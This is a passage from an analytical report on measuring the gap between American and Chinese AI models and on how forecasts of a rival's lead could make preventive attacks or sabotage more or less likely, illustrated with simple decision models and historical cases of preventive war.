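The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to measure than the date. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months up to December 2025. It was never shorter than four months, and it reached 14 months just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. In December 2025 the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

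These figures are imprecise. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, a score of 144.6, with a confidence interval from about 141 to 147. At 14 points a year, that six-point range equals about five months of progress, which is most of the average gap. Errors that affect both countries' models alike would partly cancel out when their scores are compared, but other errors would not.

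Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison is a rough guide to the national gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. Since January 2026, the lag has averaged four months, or eight points, according to Epoch AI.

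At 14 points a year, however, gaining eight points should take seven months. Both figures can be right, because progress at the frontier comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, while the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model catching up. One adviser could truthfully tell a government that China was four months behind, and another that catching up would take seven months at the usual pace.

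The choice of tests makes an even larger difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, and two of them used questions that developers could not have trained on.

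To combine the tests, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability a and a task has difficulty b, the chance that the model solves it is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so by CAISI's estimate GPT-5.5's odds of solving such a task were about twelve times as high. The gap varies widely by skill, so how far China is behind depends on which skills one thinks matter. The two models tied at 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on translating software from one programming language to another GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek's model 44.

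*How far behind are open models* finds that public tests underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with tests whose questions are private. It also notes that testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, objects that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simple, standardised setups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. A model might therefore do better or worse in practice than its score suggests.

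Cyber capability bears more directly on a state's ability to harm its rivals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up.

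AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI warns that its results provide no evidence about other capabilities. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later evidence suggests that open models did not match those jumps quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was significantly below the newest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months.

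Press reports from the autumn of 2026 drew very different conclusions from public data. In October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3 per cent. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. New American models and tighter limits on China's access to chips may explain some of the difference. But the 3 per cent figure compares only the best scores on one test, LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. Nobody can convert that gap into months without knowing how long the last few points take to gain. On a different index, which Tom's Hardware cites, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading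 Chinese model 47.

### What do published models leave out?

All these estimates are based on models that outsiders can use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. It therefore adds about two months to Epoch's average of seven. This correction is a guess, and a rival that fears a secret breakthrough would care most about this hidden part of the gap.

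The measured gap also depends on what the leader allows others to learn. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. They can also buy older training materials cheaply and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the institute thinks distillation reduces that lead by about half.

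The evidence for the second figure is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, but the argument matters for forecasts. If a company started an intelligence recursion and kept the resulting models to itself, its followers would lose most of what they now learn by drafting. The gap could then grow towards 13 months even if neither country's researchers became any better or worse. Projecting the present gap forward would miss this, because that gap arose while the leaders were regularly selling access to their best models. A state that could steal the secret models would lose much less ground.

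American companies have begun to restrict distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the cut is that large, the gap may widen for a reason that has little to do with Chinese research and that Chinese forecasters would have struggled to predict.

### Can one government see another's progress?

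Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could follow each other's AI development closely enough for MAIM to work. In his AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that Hendrycks and colleagues rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much, and they are harder to see from outside. Delaney made the same point about algorithms.

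Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that surprised financial markets and much of the AI industry in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed considerably less money and hardware than American companies, which it attributed partly to its algorithms. Arnold cites a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The report took this to mean that American intelligence had not gone beyond initial research on the company.

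R1 is good evidence that governments can underestimate a rival, but it did not put China ahead. It scored about 139 on Epoch's index, against 143 for OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. The surprise still affects opinion in Washington. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people there still suspect China of having a hidden advantage that the tests don't capture. After a surprise like this, a government may overestimate its rival the next time.

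Arnold describes how American analysts could make each kind of mistake. They could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. That false alarm might lead to sabotage of a harmless project. The analysts could also overlook a powerful new model design, which tracking hardware would not reveal, and find out only when it was too late to respond.

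People often cite public electricity figures as a sign that China will win, because it generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of that power and that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and memory, which electricity cannot replace. Still, if capability depends on computing power as closely as the Institute for Progress assumes, a state that can count its rival's chips can at least rule out some very large leads.

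Forecasting the other's progress is not equally hard for China and the United States. China has to watch a dozen or more American laboratories that work on advanced models, but Arnold agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that the laboratories' security is lax. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American analysts get a good view of finished work, but Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because of their close ties to the state. China may therefore see American research while it is under way, while the United States may learn of Chinese advances mainly at release. The two governments would then expect different amounts of warning.

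Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any AI race, but this does not refute Arnold's factual claim. MAIM also needs good observation more than other policies do, because governments are meant to act on what they observe. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will eventually check the location of one another's chips and use AI to help inspect data centres. Location checks would improve the count of chips but would not show what the chips were doing. Inspections might show this, but Arnold objects that the AI tools for them do not exist yet and may come too late.

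The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know where the critical threshold lies before anyone reaches superintelligence. An inspector who could read every test result in a laboratory would know what its models can do today, but she would still have to judge how close they were to a threshold that no one has seen a model cross.

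### How wrong could a forecast of the lead be?

A lead is the difference between two dates, so it contains the errors in both. Suppose analysts expect the United States to reach some capability four months before China, and that their forecast for each country has a standard deviation of 12 months. Assume too that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of each forecast and r is the correlation between the two errors, the standard deviation of the lead is

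s × √(2(1 − r))

If the errors are independent (r = 0), the lead has a standard deviation of about 17 months, more than four times the lead itself, and China, the apparent laggard, has a 41 per cent chance of getting there first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to about 5.4 months and China's chance falls to 23 per cent.

| Forecast lead of 4 months | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
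|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the lead | 17 months | 5.4 months |
| Apparent laggard arrives first | 41% | 23% |
| Leader arrives at least a year ahead | 32% | 7% |

The bottom row probably matters most to a government considering an attack, since it has more reason to fear a long lead than a short one. If the forecast errors for the two countries are independent, there is nearly a one in three chance that a modest forecast lead turns out to be a year or more. That chance is only 7 per cent if the errors are correlated, even though the forecast for each country is no more accurate on its own.

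Recent history suggests that errors in forecasting the two countries' AGI dates are strongly correlated. The pace of frontier progress nearly doubled in 2024, which would have thrown off most predictions of when any given capability would arrive. But Chinese progress sped up as well, and the gap Epoch measured stayed between 4 and 14 months. Developers in both countries use similar methods and learn from each other's publications, so an obstacle or a breakthrough tends to move both dates. Forecasters can therefore judge who is ahead fairly accurately even if they badly misjudge when AGI will arrive.

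Secrecy could weaken this link. If the leader stopped releasing its models, a breakthrough in one country would no longer help the other, and the expected lead would also grow. If that lead were 13 months, the Institute for Progress's figure for a race without distillation, and the errors were independent, the laggard would arrive first about 22 per cent of the time and the leader would be at least a year ahead about 52 per cent of the time. Real errors would probably still be somewhat correlated, since both countries would face the same technical obstacles. The present gap is a fairly reliable guide to the future lead only while the race stays as open as it has been.

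### Would the lead be decisive, and how long could an attack stop it?

The power a country gains from an AI lead depends on the difference in capability, and so on the speed of progress as well as the time between the two countries. Delaney stresses in his IAPS paper that there is no fixed threshold at which the United States would become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China. At the current 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lead amounts to about eight points. If automated research made progress three and a half times faster, the same lead would be about 28 points, which is the distance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

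Nobody knows how much military advantage a 28-point lead would give. The index summarises tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, and no state is known to have used such a lead to defeat another's army, let alone its nuclear forces. Delaney observes that a government could use spies to assess a rival's AI accurately and still fail to predict its consequences, because forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development.

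He also distinguishes two kinds of superiority. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly achieve its aims against any opponent, though perhaps with heavy losses. A state with what he calls an overwhelming advantage could do so with almost no losses. A leading state that could win only by risking some of its cities might never try, so an analyst would have to forecast how much that state was willing to lose as well as what its weapons could do.

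Policymakers do not seem to have a figure in mind either. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger American lead how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. They were discussing the lead that would let the United States safely slow down, which is a different question from whether a lead would let it dominate. But if officials cannot say how large a lead would make their own country safe, they are unlikely to be much better at estimating the lead that would endanger a rival.

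Estimates of the window in which an attack could still stop a project vary even more. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja, as well as Delaney, expect months to years. No experiment has tested either view, because both concern AI research done almost entirely by machines, which has not happened.

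Delaney thinks a sudden jump would be surprising because progress has been so steady, and the straight-line rise in Epoch's index since 2024 supports his view. But an average over many skills can hide a jump in one of them. AISI counts the cyber gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. A leader could use such gains to protect its own project from sabotage, so the time available to an attacker might shrink abruptly while general progress looked normal.

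Outsiders would have only part of a recursion's duration in which to stop it, because they would not know about it at first. If ChinaTalk's rough correction is right, a rival that relied on published models would learn of a new capability about two months late. That delay would still leave time to respond if a recursion took a year, but a six-week recursion would be over before the rival heard of it.

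## When does a better forecast make an attack more likely?

A government that fears a rival's decisive lead has to choose between attacking and waiting before it knows whether the lead will come. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how a forecast changes that choice. The model leaves out the bargaining that the condition for preventive war describes, and it assumes that the rival's AI development continues unchanged whatever the government learns.

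### The attack threshold

Let q be the probability that the rival will gain a decisive lead, and L the loss this would cause the government. An attack costs c whether or not a lead was coming, and it prevents the lead with probability s. A government that waits expects to lose qL. A government that attacks pays c and still expects to lose (1 − s)qL, because the attack may fail. Attacking is therefore better when

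q > c / (sL)

The right-hand side is the attack threshold. If c = 20, s = 0.5 and L = 100, the threshold is 20/50, or 0.4. A government that thinks a decisive lead is 30 per cent likely will wait, and one that thinks it is 50 per cent likely will attack.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, derive the same condition for an attack that always works (s = 1). In their version, the rival is certain to gain dominance but might not turn aggressive. They also point out that China or another US adversary may separately doubt whether a decisive lead is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use the lead to threaten other countries' survival.

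Only the second doubt concerns the speed of American AI development. Suppose Chinese leaders put the first probability at 0.7 and the third at 0.5, and L is what they would lose if the United States did use its lead against them. Even if they knew from a perfect forecast that the United States would be first to superintelligence, the chance of that loss would be at most 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. That is still below 0.4, so they would wait. To cross the threshold, they would have to change their minds about what superintelligence can do or what Washington wants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives one reason to keep the first probability low. It argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country with today's systems, but not over one that is only slightly behind.

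### Two governments with the same forecast

A government's prior is its estimate, before it receives a forecast, of the probability that its rival will gain a decisive lead. If the prior is 0.2, below the threshold for attacking, the government never attacks without a forecast. With a perfect forecast, it attacks whenever a decisive lead is coming, which is 20 per cent of the time.

Now suppose its analysts are right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not a lead is coming. In 100 such situations, 20 involve a real lead, and the analysts warn of 16 of them. They also raise 16 false alarms among the other 80. Half of all warnings are therefore true, so after a warning the government puts q at 0.5 and attacks. It attacks in 32 of the 100 situations, and in half of those the rival was never going to gain a decisive lead.

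A government with a prior of 0.6 starts above the threshold, so without a forecast it always attacks. With a perfect forecast, it attacks 60 per cent of the time. With the analysts who are right 80 per cent of the time, it receives 48 true warnings and 8 false alarms in 100 situations, so it attacks in 56 of them. The analysts reassure it in the other 44. They are wrong in 12 of those, but q is then about 0.27, which is below the threshold, so the government does not attack.

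| Accuracy of the forecast | Prior 0.2: attacks | Prior 0.2: attacks with no lead coming | Prior 0.6: attacks | Prior 0.6: attacks with no lead coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 12% |
| 75% | 35% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% | 16% | 56% | 8% |
| 90% | 26% | 8% | 58% | 4% |
| Perfect | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

A more accurate forecast therefore makes an attack more likely when a calm government would otherwise have waited, because the government learns when attacking would be worthwhile. A frightened government that would otherwise have attacked becomes less likely to do so, because it learns when an attack would be pointless.

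For the calm government, the most dangerous forecast is one just accurate enough to act on. If the analysts are right less than about 73 per cent of the time, a warning leaves q below 0.4 and the government ignores it. Just above that level of accuracy, it attacks 36 per cent of the time, and three fifths of those attacks follow false alarms. More accurate forecasts lead to fewer attacks, but never to none. For anyone who wants to avoid an attack, a middling forecast can therefore be worse than no forecast or a perfect one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes present assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. Governments may be right to ignore such assessments now, and the risk of an attack could rise as governments begin to trust them.

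The government has no reason to refuse the middling forecast. With a prior of 0.2, it expects to lose 20 without a forecast, 18.4 with the 80 per cent forecast and 14 with a perfect one. It attacks more often because attacking after a warning serves its interests on average. But false alarms harm the rival and any other country drawn into the conflict, so a government that sensibly improves its own forecasting can make the world more dangerous. The pattern may carry over to a rival that reacts, since *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) also finds that an attacker behaves more aggressively with less accurate intelligence than with highly accurate intelligence.

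The likelihood of an attack also depends heavily on which mistakes analysts prefer to make. Analysts who expect blame for missing a threat have a reason to warn too often. Suppose they catch 95 per cent of real leads but also warn in 30 per cent of the cases where no lead is coming. A government with a prior of 0.2 would then attack 43 per cent of the time, and more than half of those attacks would follow false alarms. If analysts who were slower to warn caught only 65 per cent of real leads but raised false alarms in just 5 per cent of the other cases, the government would attack 17 per cent of the time. It would also lose less on average (16.9 against 19.1), even though these analysts would miss 35 per cent of real leads.

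### Are governments too frightened or too calm?

If more accurate forecasts push frightened and calm governments in opposite directions, their effect on the US-China race depends on whether the two governments are frightened or calm. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, gives a reason to think that governments are usually too frightened. He studies "windows", periods in which a declining state can still fight on good terms. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, he calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality" and quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war usually amounts to suicide from fear of death. He lists Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 among the states that went to war over a window.

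If he is right, better forecasts should mostly prevent attacks. Suppose a government believes q is 0.6, but decisive leads occur only 20 per cent of the time. It attacks every time without a forecast, 32 per cent of the time with the 80 per cent forecast, and 20 per cent of the time with a perfect one. But his evidence comes largely from wars that broke out, and a sample of wars would probably include many leaders who exaggerated the danger. It is harder to find records of governments that correctly saw little danger, or missed a real one, and stayed at peace.

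Rendall and colleagues think that most policymakers are too calm about superintelligence. Without concrete evidence or experience of it, they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This makes them careless about losing control of AI, but it may also reduce the risk of preventive war. An attack would become more likely if a rival's leading systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. In the model, complacent governments have a low prior, and evidence that corrects it could lead them to attack. If they believe q is 0.2 and it is really 0.6, the 80 per cent forecast raises the probability of an attack from zero to 56 per cent.

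Van Evera describes threats that generals had studied for years, such as a neighbour's army or railways. AI is newer, and the wide disagreement about when AGI will arrive suggests that most governments have not settled on any estimate. Rendall and colleagues' account therefore seems to fit the present better. But a shock such as DeepSeek-R1, or a public claim that recursive self-improvement has begun, could quickly frighten a calm government. A more accurate forecast would then make that government less likely to attack.

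The same government can also be above the threshold for one kind of attack and below it for another. Suppose covert sabotage costs 5 instead of 20. The threshold falls to 0.1, so a government with a prior of 0.2 would sabotage its rival without any forecast. With the 80 per cent forecast, it would do so only 32 per cent of the time, because an all-clear lowers q to about 0.06. At this prior, better forecasts would therefore make sabotage less likely and an attack that costs 20 more likely.

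An attacker might lose 60 by openly striking a nuclear power. The threshold would then be 1.2, which is higher than any probability, so no forecast could prompt the strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. Yet they think either might risk nuclear war rather than accept the other's decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. If leaders value what they would lose to a rival with that advantage at 200, the threshold for an open strike drops to 0.6. For a warning to persuade a government with a prior of 0.2 to strike, the forecast would then have to be right about 86 per cent of the time. Attacks that would do the attacker more harm require more accurate forecasts, so better forecasting is most likely to make the worst kind of attack possible.

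### How does a date change the decision?

A government may be fairly sure that a lead is coming without knowing when. The longer it can safely wait, the more chance it has to negotiate or catch up. Suppose an attack works only before the rival reaches the decisive capability, and the rival is equally likely to reach it in any of the next 24 months. If the government waits six months, there is a 25 per cent chance that it will be too late.

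Now suppose that a better forecast narrows the date to months 11 to 13. The government can spend ten months on diplomacy without any risk, but then it faces a deadline. The chance of arrival is one in three in month 11, and if arrival hasn't happened by the end of month 12, it is certain in month 13. With the vague forecast, the risk starts at one in 24 and rises slowly.

Whether the deadline makes an attack more likely depends on how promising the talks are. Suppose, with c, s and L unchanged, that the lead is certain to come unless a settlement or an attack prevents it. The government would lose 100 if the lead arrived and 70 on average if it attacked (20 from the attack itself, plus an even chance of losing 100 anyway). Compared with attacking now, waiting another month would reduce its loss by 70 if the talks produced a settlement, but increase it by 30 if the lead arrived first.

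If each month of talks has a 5 per cent chance of success, a government with the vague forecast does best to talk for up to 15 months and then attack. It reaches a settlement 38 per cent of the time and attacks 17 per cent of the time, and in the other 45 per cent of cases the lead arrives while it is still talking. With the narrow forecast, it talks for up to ten months, settles 40 per cent of the time and attacks the other 60 per cent. The government with the narrow forecast avoids being surprised by the lead, mostly by attacking more often.

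If the talks have only a 1 per cent chance of success each month, the narrow forecast makes an attack less likely. A government with the vague forecast attacks at once, because another month of talks is not worth the risk. With the narrow forecast, it still talks for ten months and avoids an attack about one time in ten. Knowing the date, like having a better estimate of q, therefore makes an attack less likely if the government would otherwise have attacked immediately, and more likely if it would otherwise have let time pass.

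Van Evera suggests that talks go worse under a deadline, whereas the calculation assumes they go equally well with or without one. A state that sees its window closing wants to settle disputes while it is still strong, so it cuts negotiations short and may leave no time for a clear warning. He cites the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, when hurried talks failed and Finland misread Soviet determination. A deadline does the most damage when the government learns of it late. If the narrow forecast arrives in month 9, the government learns the deadline too late for the months of diplomacy that made knowing it valuable.

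A plan also takes time to carry out. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which presents a mathematical model for intelligence analysts, holds that a warning must be timed to balance false alerts against missed ones and to leave enough time for the response. If an operation takes three months to prepare, the ten safe months become seven. With the vague forecast, even an operation whose preparation starts on the first day has a 12.5 per cent chance of coming too late. A government in that position may begin preparing before it has decided to attack, and the rival may notice.

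Levy writes in *Preventive War* that before 1914, Germany's military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, it was worried about the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway. Both countries went to war while they still had some time left. A known date gave their leaders time to fight as well as to negotiate.

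Levy argues that when leaders do not know how strong a rival will become, they judge partly by how fast it is growing. A forecast of rapid progress can therefore raise both q and L. For AI this inference has some basis, since a lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster. Levy adds that a rapid shift leaves less time to find allies, build up strength or reach an accommodation. The expected duration of the rival's advantage also matters. In the mid-1930s, British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers this critical to their choice of appeasement. Patell and Guest make a similar point about AI, that a country that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

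### What if the government learns where to strike?

Intelligence about a rival's AI often concerns more than the likelihood of a lead. It may reveal which site is running the important work, when a training run will begin, or who has access, and this raises s, the chance that an attack succeeds. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold for attacking falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A government that puts q at 0.3 would have waited before but will now attack, even though it thinks the danger is no greater.

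*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, describes this sequence. Its measures against a rival's project begin with espionage, and states that know what to target can move on to covert sabotage. Espionage can also make a government act on much weaker evidence. With a prior of 0.2 and s = 0.5, the government acts on a warning only if its analysts are right at least 73 per cent of the time. With s = 0.8, they need to be right only 57 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, a government with s = 0.8 attacks 44 per cent of the time, and nearly three quarters of those attacks follow false alarms. An intelligence service that is good at finding targets but poor at judging progress is therefore more dangerous than one that is poor at both.

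Espionage can also lower s. Spies may learn that the developers keep copies of their models elsewhere or could rebuild a damaged system within weeks. If s falls to 0.2, the threshold reaches 1 and the government will not attack even if it is sure that a lead is coming. Levy puts particular weight on how long the victim of a limited strike would need to rebuild. If a rival can repair the damage within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to be worth the risk. In the model, s should therefore measure how much of the expected loss an attack removes, and it should be lower for an attack that only postpones the lead than for one that prevents it.

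Nobody can be sure what s would be for an AI project. Barnett and Scher think the visibility of these projects and the potential for sabotage are probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that either could change and that both are hard to predict. Suppose a government thinks s is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and puts q at 0.3. On average s is 0.5, so it waits. If its spies then discover the true value, it attacks half the time. For this government, better information about the target makes an attack more likely, just as a better forecast of the lead does.

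The effect is largest where attackers generally have the advantage. Van Evera argues that when conquest is easy, windows are larger and states are less willing to negotiate. Improvements in AI may make cyberattacks easier or harder, depending on whether they help attackers or defenders more, so s could rise or fall a lot while a government's estimate of q stays the same.

### Do real leaders decide like this?

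The model's decision-maker weighs losses only by their probabilities. But Levy cites psychological research which finds that people accept more risk when they face losses, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have. This tendency could make a very accurate forecast more dangerous. Suppose c is 60 and the forecast makes a decisive lead certain. A leader would lose 100 by waiting and an average of 110 by attacking, so the model's decision-maker waits. But attacking also offers an even chance of losing only 60, and a leader desperate to avoid the full loss may take it. When q is 0.2, waiting offers a good chance of losing nothing, so the same leader would wait. A forecast that turns a possible decline into a certain one thus makes attacking look like the only way to avoid the full loss. Levy gives Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 as an example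 of accepting risk when facing decline and a bleak future.

Short time horizons, by contrast, discourage preventive attack. A leader who attacks faces the political consequences now, whereas one who waits can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it uncharacteristic of politicians to gamble enormous stakes on a speculative long-term gain. A forecast that puts superintelligence 15 years away may therefore have little effect even if leaders believe it. If a better forecast moves the date to within their own term, they will take it more seriously, whether or not q changes.

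Some leaders also come to think that war is unavoidable. Levy's earlier article quotes the German chief of staff Moltke as saying in 1912, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better". This belief lowers the threshold for attack because attacking now seems to add less harm. If leaders expect an even chance of having to fight an equally damaging war later anyway, fighting now adds only 10 to their expected losses from war, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. An accurate forecast of AI progress would not correct this belief.

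The model also assumes that the government knows how much harm it would suffer by attacking. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, names five conditions that make war more likely, including shifts in relative power. He thinks four of them are rare today and only false optimism about a war's outcome is common. That kind of optimism can make a useful forecast harmful. Suppose the government believes c is 15 when it is really 40, so it sets its threshold for attacking at 0.3 instead of 0.8. With a prior of 0.2 and no forecast, it waits and loses 20 on average. With the 80 per cent forecast, it attacks after every warning and loses 24.8 on average. A more accurate estimate of q is therefore sure to help only if the government is also realistic about the harm it would suffer by attacking.

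Those costs include more than the victim's retaliation. Levy reports Scott Silverstone's argument that British leaders rejected force against Germany in 1936 partly because they feared even a successful war would leave an unstable and illegitimate political order. A state that attacked a rival's AI companies might lose allies and trade, and it would set a precedent for other states to attack its own companies. These effects are hard to quantify, and officials preparing an operation have little incentive to try.

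Finally, domestic politics may affect c. Schweller claims in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this too strong but finds it plausible that voters and legislatures make such wars harder for democracies. If so, democratic leaders have a higher c and should attack only on strong evidence. American policy has not always required such evidence. Stern and Wiener's *Precaution Against Terrorism* describes how the Bush administration's 2002 strategy called for attacks on potential enemies whose capacities and intentions were uncertain, and shifted the burden of proof to those enemies. In the model, this amounts to a very low threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and a prior of 0.2, even an all-clear from analysts who are right 80 per cent of the time leaves q at about 0.06, so the government attacks whatever they report.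 An all-clear would prevent an attack only if the analysts were right more than about 83 per cent of the time.

How often a government attacks, and how often it does so by mistake, also depends on how it combines its sources. Suppose two agencies each produce forecasts that are 80 per cent accurate and make their errors independently. With a prior of 0.2, a government that attacks when either agency warns will attack 48 per cent of the time, and three fifths of those attacks will follow false alarms. If it requires both to warn, it will attack 16 per cent of the time, and a fifth of those attacks will be mistakes. Requiring both warnings helps less if the agencies rely on the same satellite images or informant, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

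## How does a rival behave when it knows its progress is being forecast?

A rival that knows foreign analysts are watching its AI programme can keep building, hide the work, protect it, hurry or stop, and its choice depends partly on what it expects the analysts to report. This report has so far left that choice out by assuming that forecasts have no effect on the programme. Economists and political scientists have studied the same choice for nuclear weapons programmes. In most of their models, both sides are safer when the observer sees clearly. That is more hopeful than a calm government's reaction to better forecasts would lead one to expect, but some of the assumptions behind the result fit AI badly.

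### When is a visible build-up safer than a hidden one?

In Powell's account of preventive war, power can shift without anyone choosing it, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reply that most large, fast shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. In their game, a weaker state decides whether to invest in a new weapon. A stronger state, which may not have noticed the investment, then decides whether to attack.

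If the stronger state always notices when the weaker one invests in a weapon, there is peace. The weaker state does not invest because it knows that doing so would bring an attack and leave it worse off than if it had never started. If it has a chance of escaping notice, it may try to finish the weapon in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The stronger state knows this, so it is no longer reassured when it sees no sign of a weapon, and it may attack on suspicion even when the weaker state has built nothing.

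An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a finished weapon is worth 50 to the builder and costs 5 to make, while an attack always destroys the weapon and inflicts a loss of 40 on the builder. The observer has an attack threshold of 0.4 and never detects a programme that doesn't exist. If the observer attacks only when it detects a programme, the builder gains 50 if undetected and loses 40 if detected, before subtracting the cost of building. Once the chance of detection exceeds 50 per cent, the expected gain is less than that cost, so the builder stays out and the observer has no reason to attack.

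If the chance of detection is only 30 per cent, the gamble is worth 23, so the builder will want to take it. But if it always built, the observer would always attack, and building would waste money. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, with the builder building 49 per cent of the time and the observer attacking 78 per cent of the time when it has seen nothing. About half of all its attacks hit a state that has no programme.

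### What if the rival cannot choose to stop?

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, return to shifts in power that nobody chooses, but make them uncertain. Two states bargain over an endless stream of benefits. In each round, one proposes a division, and the other accepts it, refuses it or goes to war. If they stay at peace, chance decides whether either acquires a new weapon. The lucky event might be the arrival of a European ship with muskets to trade, as it was for the Maori tribes of early nineteenth-century New Zealand, or technical success in a nuclear programme. Bas and Coe assume that the weapon is well worth its price and that nobody could monitor an arms-control agreement closely enough to enforce it, so both states keep trying to acquire it.

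Research on preventive war finds that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. States act on the shift they expect, and that expectation may be wrong. They may attack a rival that would never have acquired the weapon they feared, or leave alone a rival that soon will.

The earlier example of a declining state, with half the prize and a war cost of 1, shows why timing matters so much. If each period is a year, and the state will lose everything if the rival's programme succeeds but will otherwise be in the same position next year, it fights only if the chance of success in the coming year is above one in six. It would tolerate a programme with a one in ten chance each year but attack one with a one in three chance, although both would do it the same harm in the end.

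Bas and Coe published a second model in 2016, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, in which the strong state receives only noisy signals of its rival's progress. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the model's main finding is that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. A forecast that brings a rival's expected completion date closer can therefore be more dangerous than the discovery that the rival has a programme.

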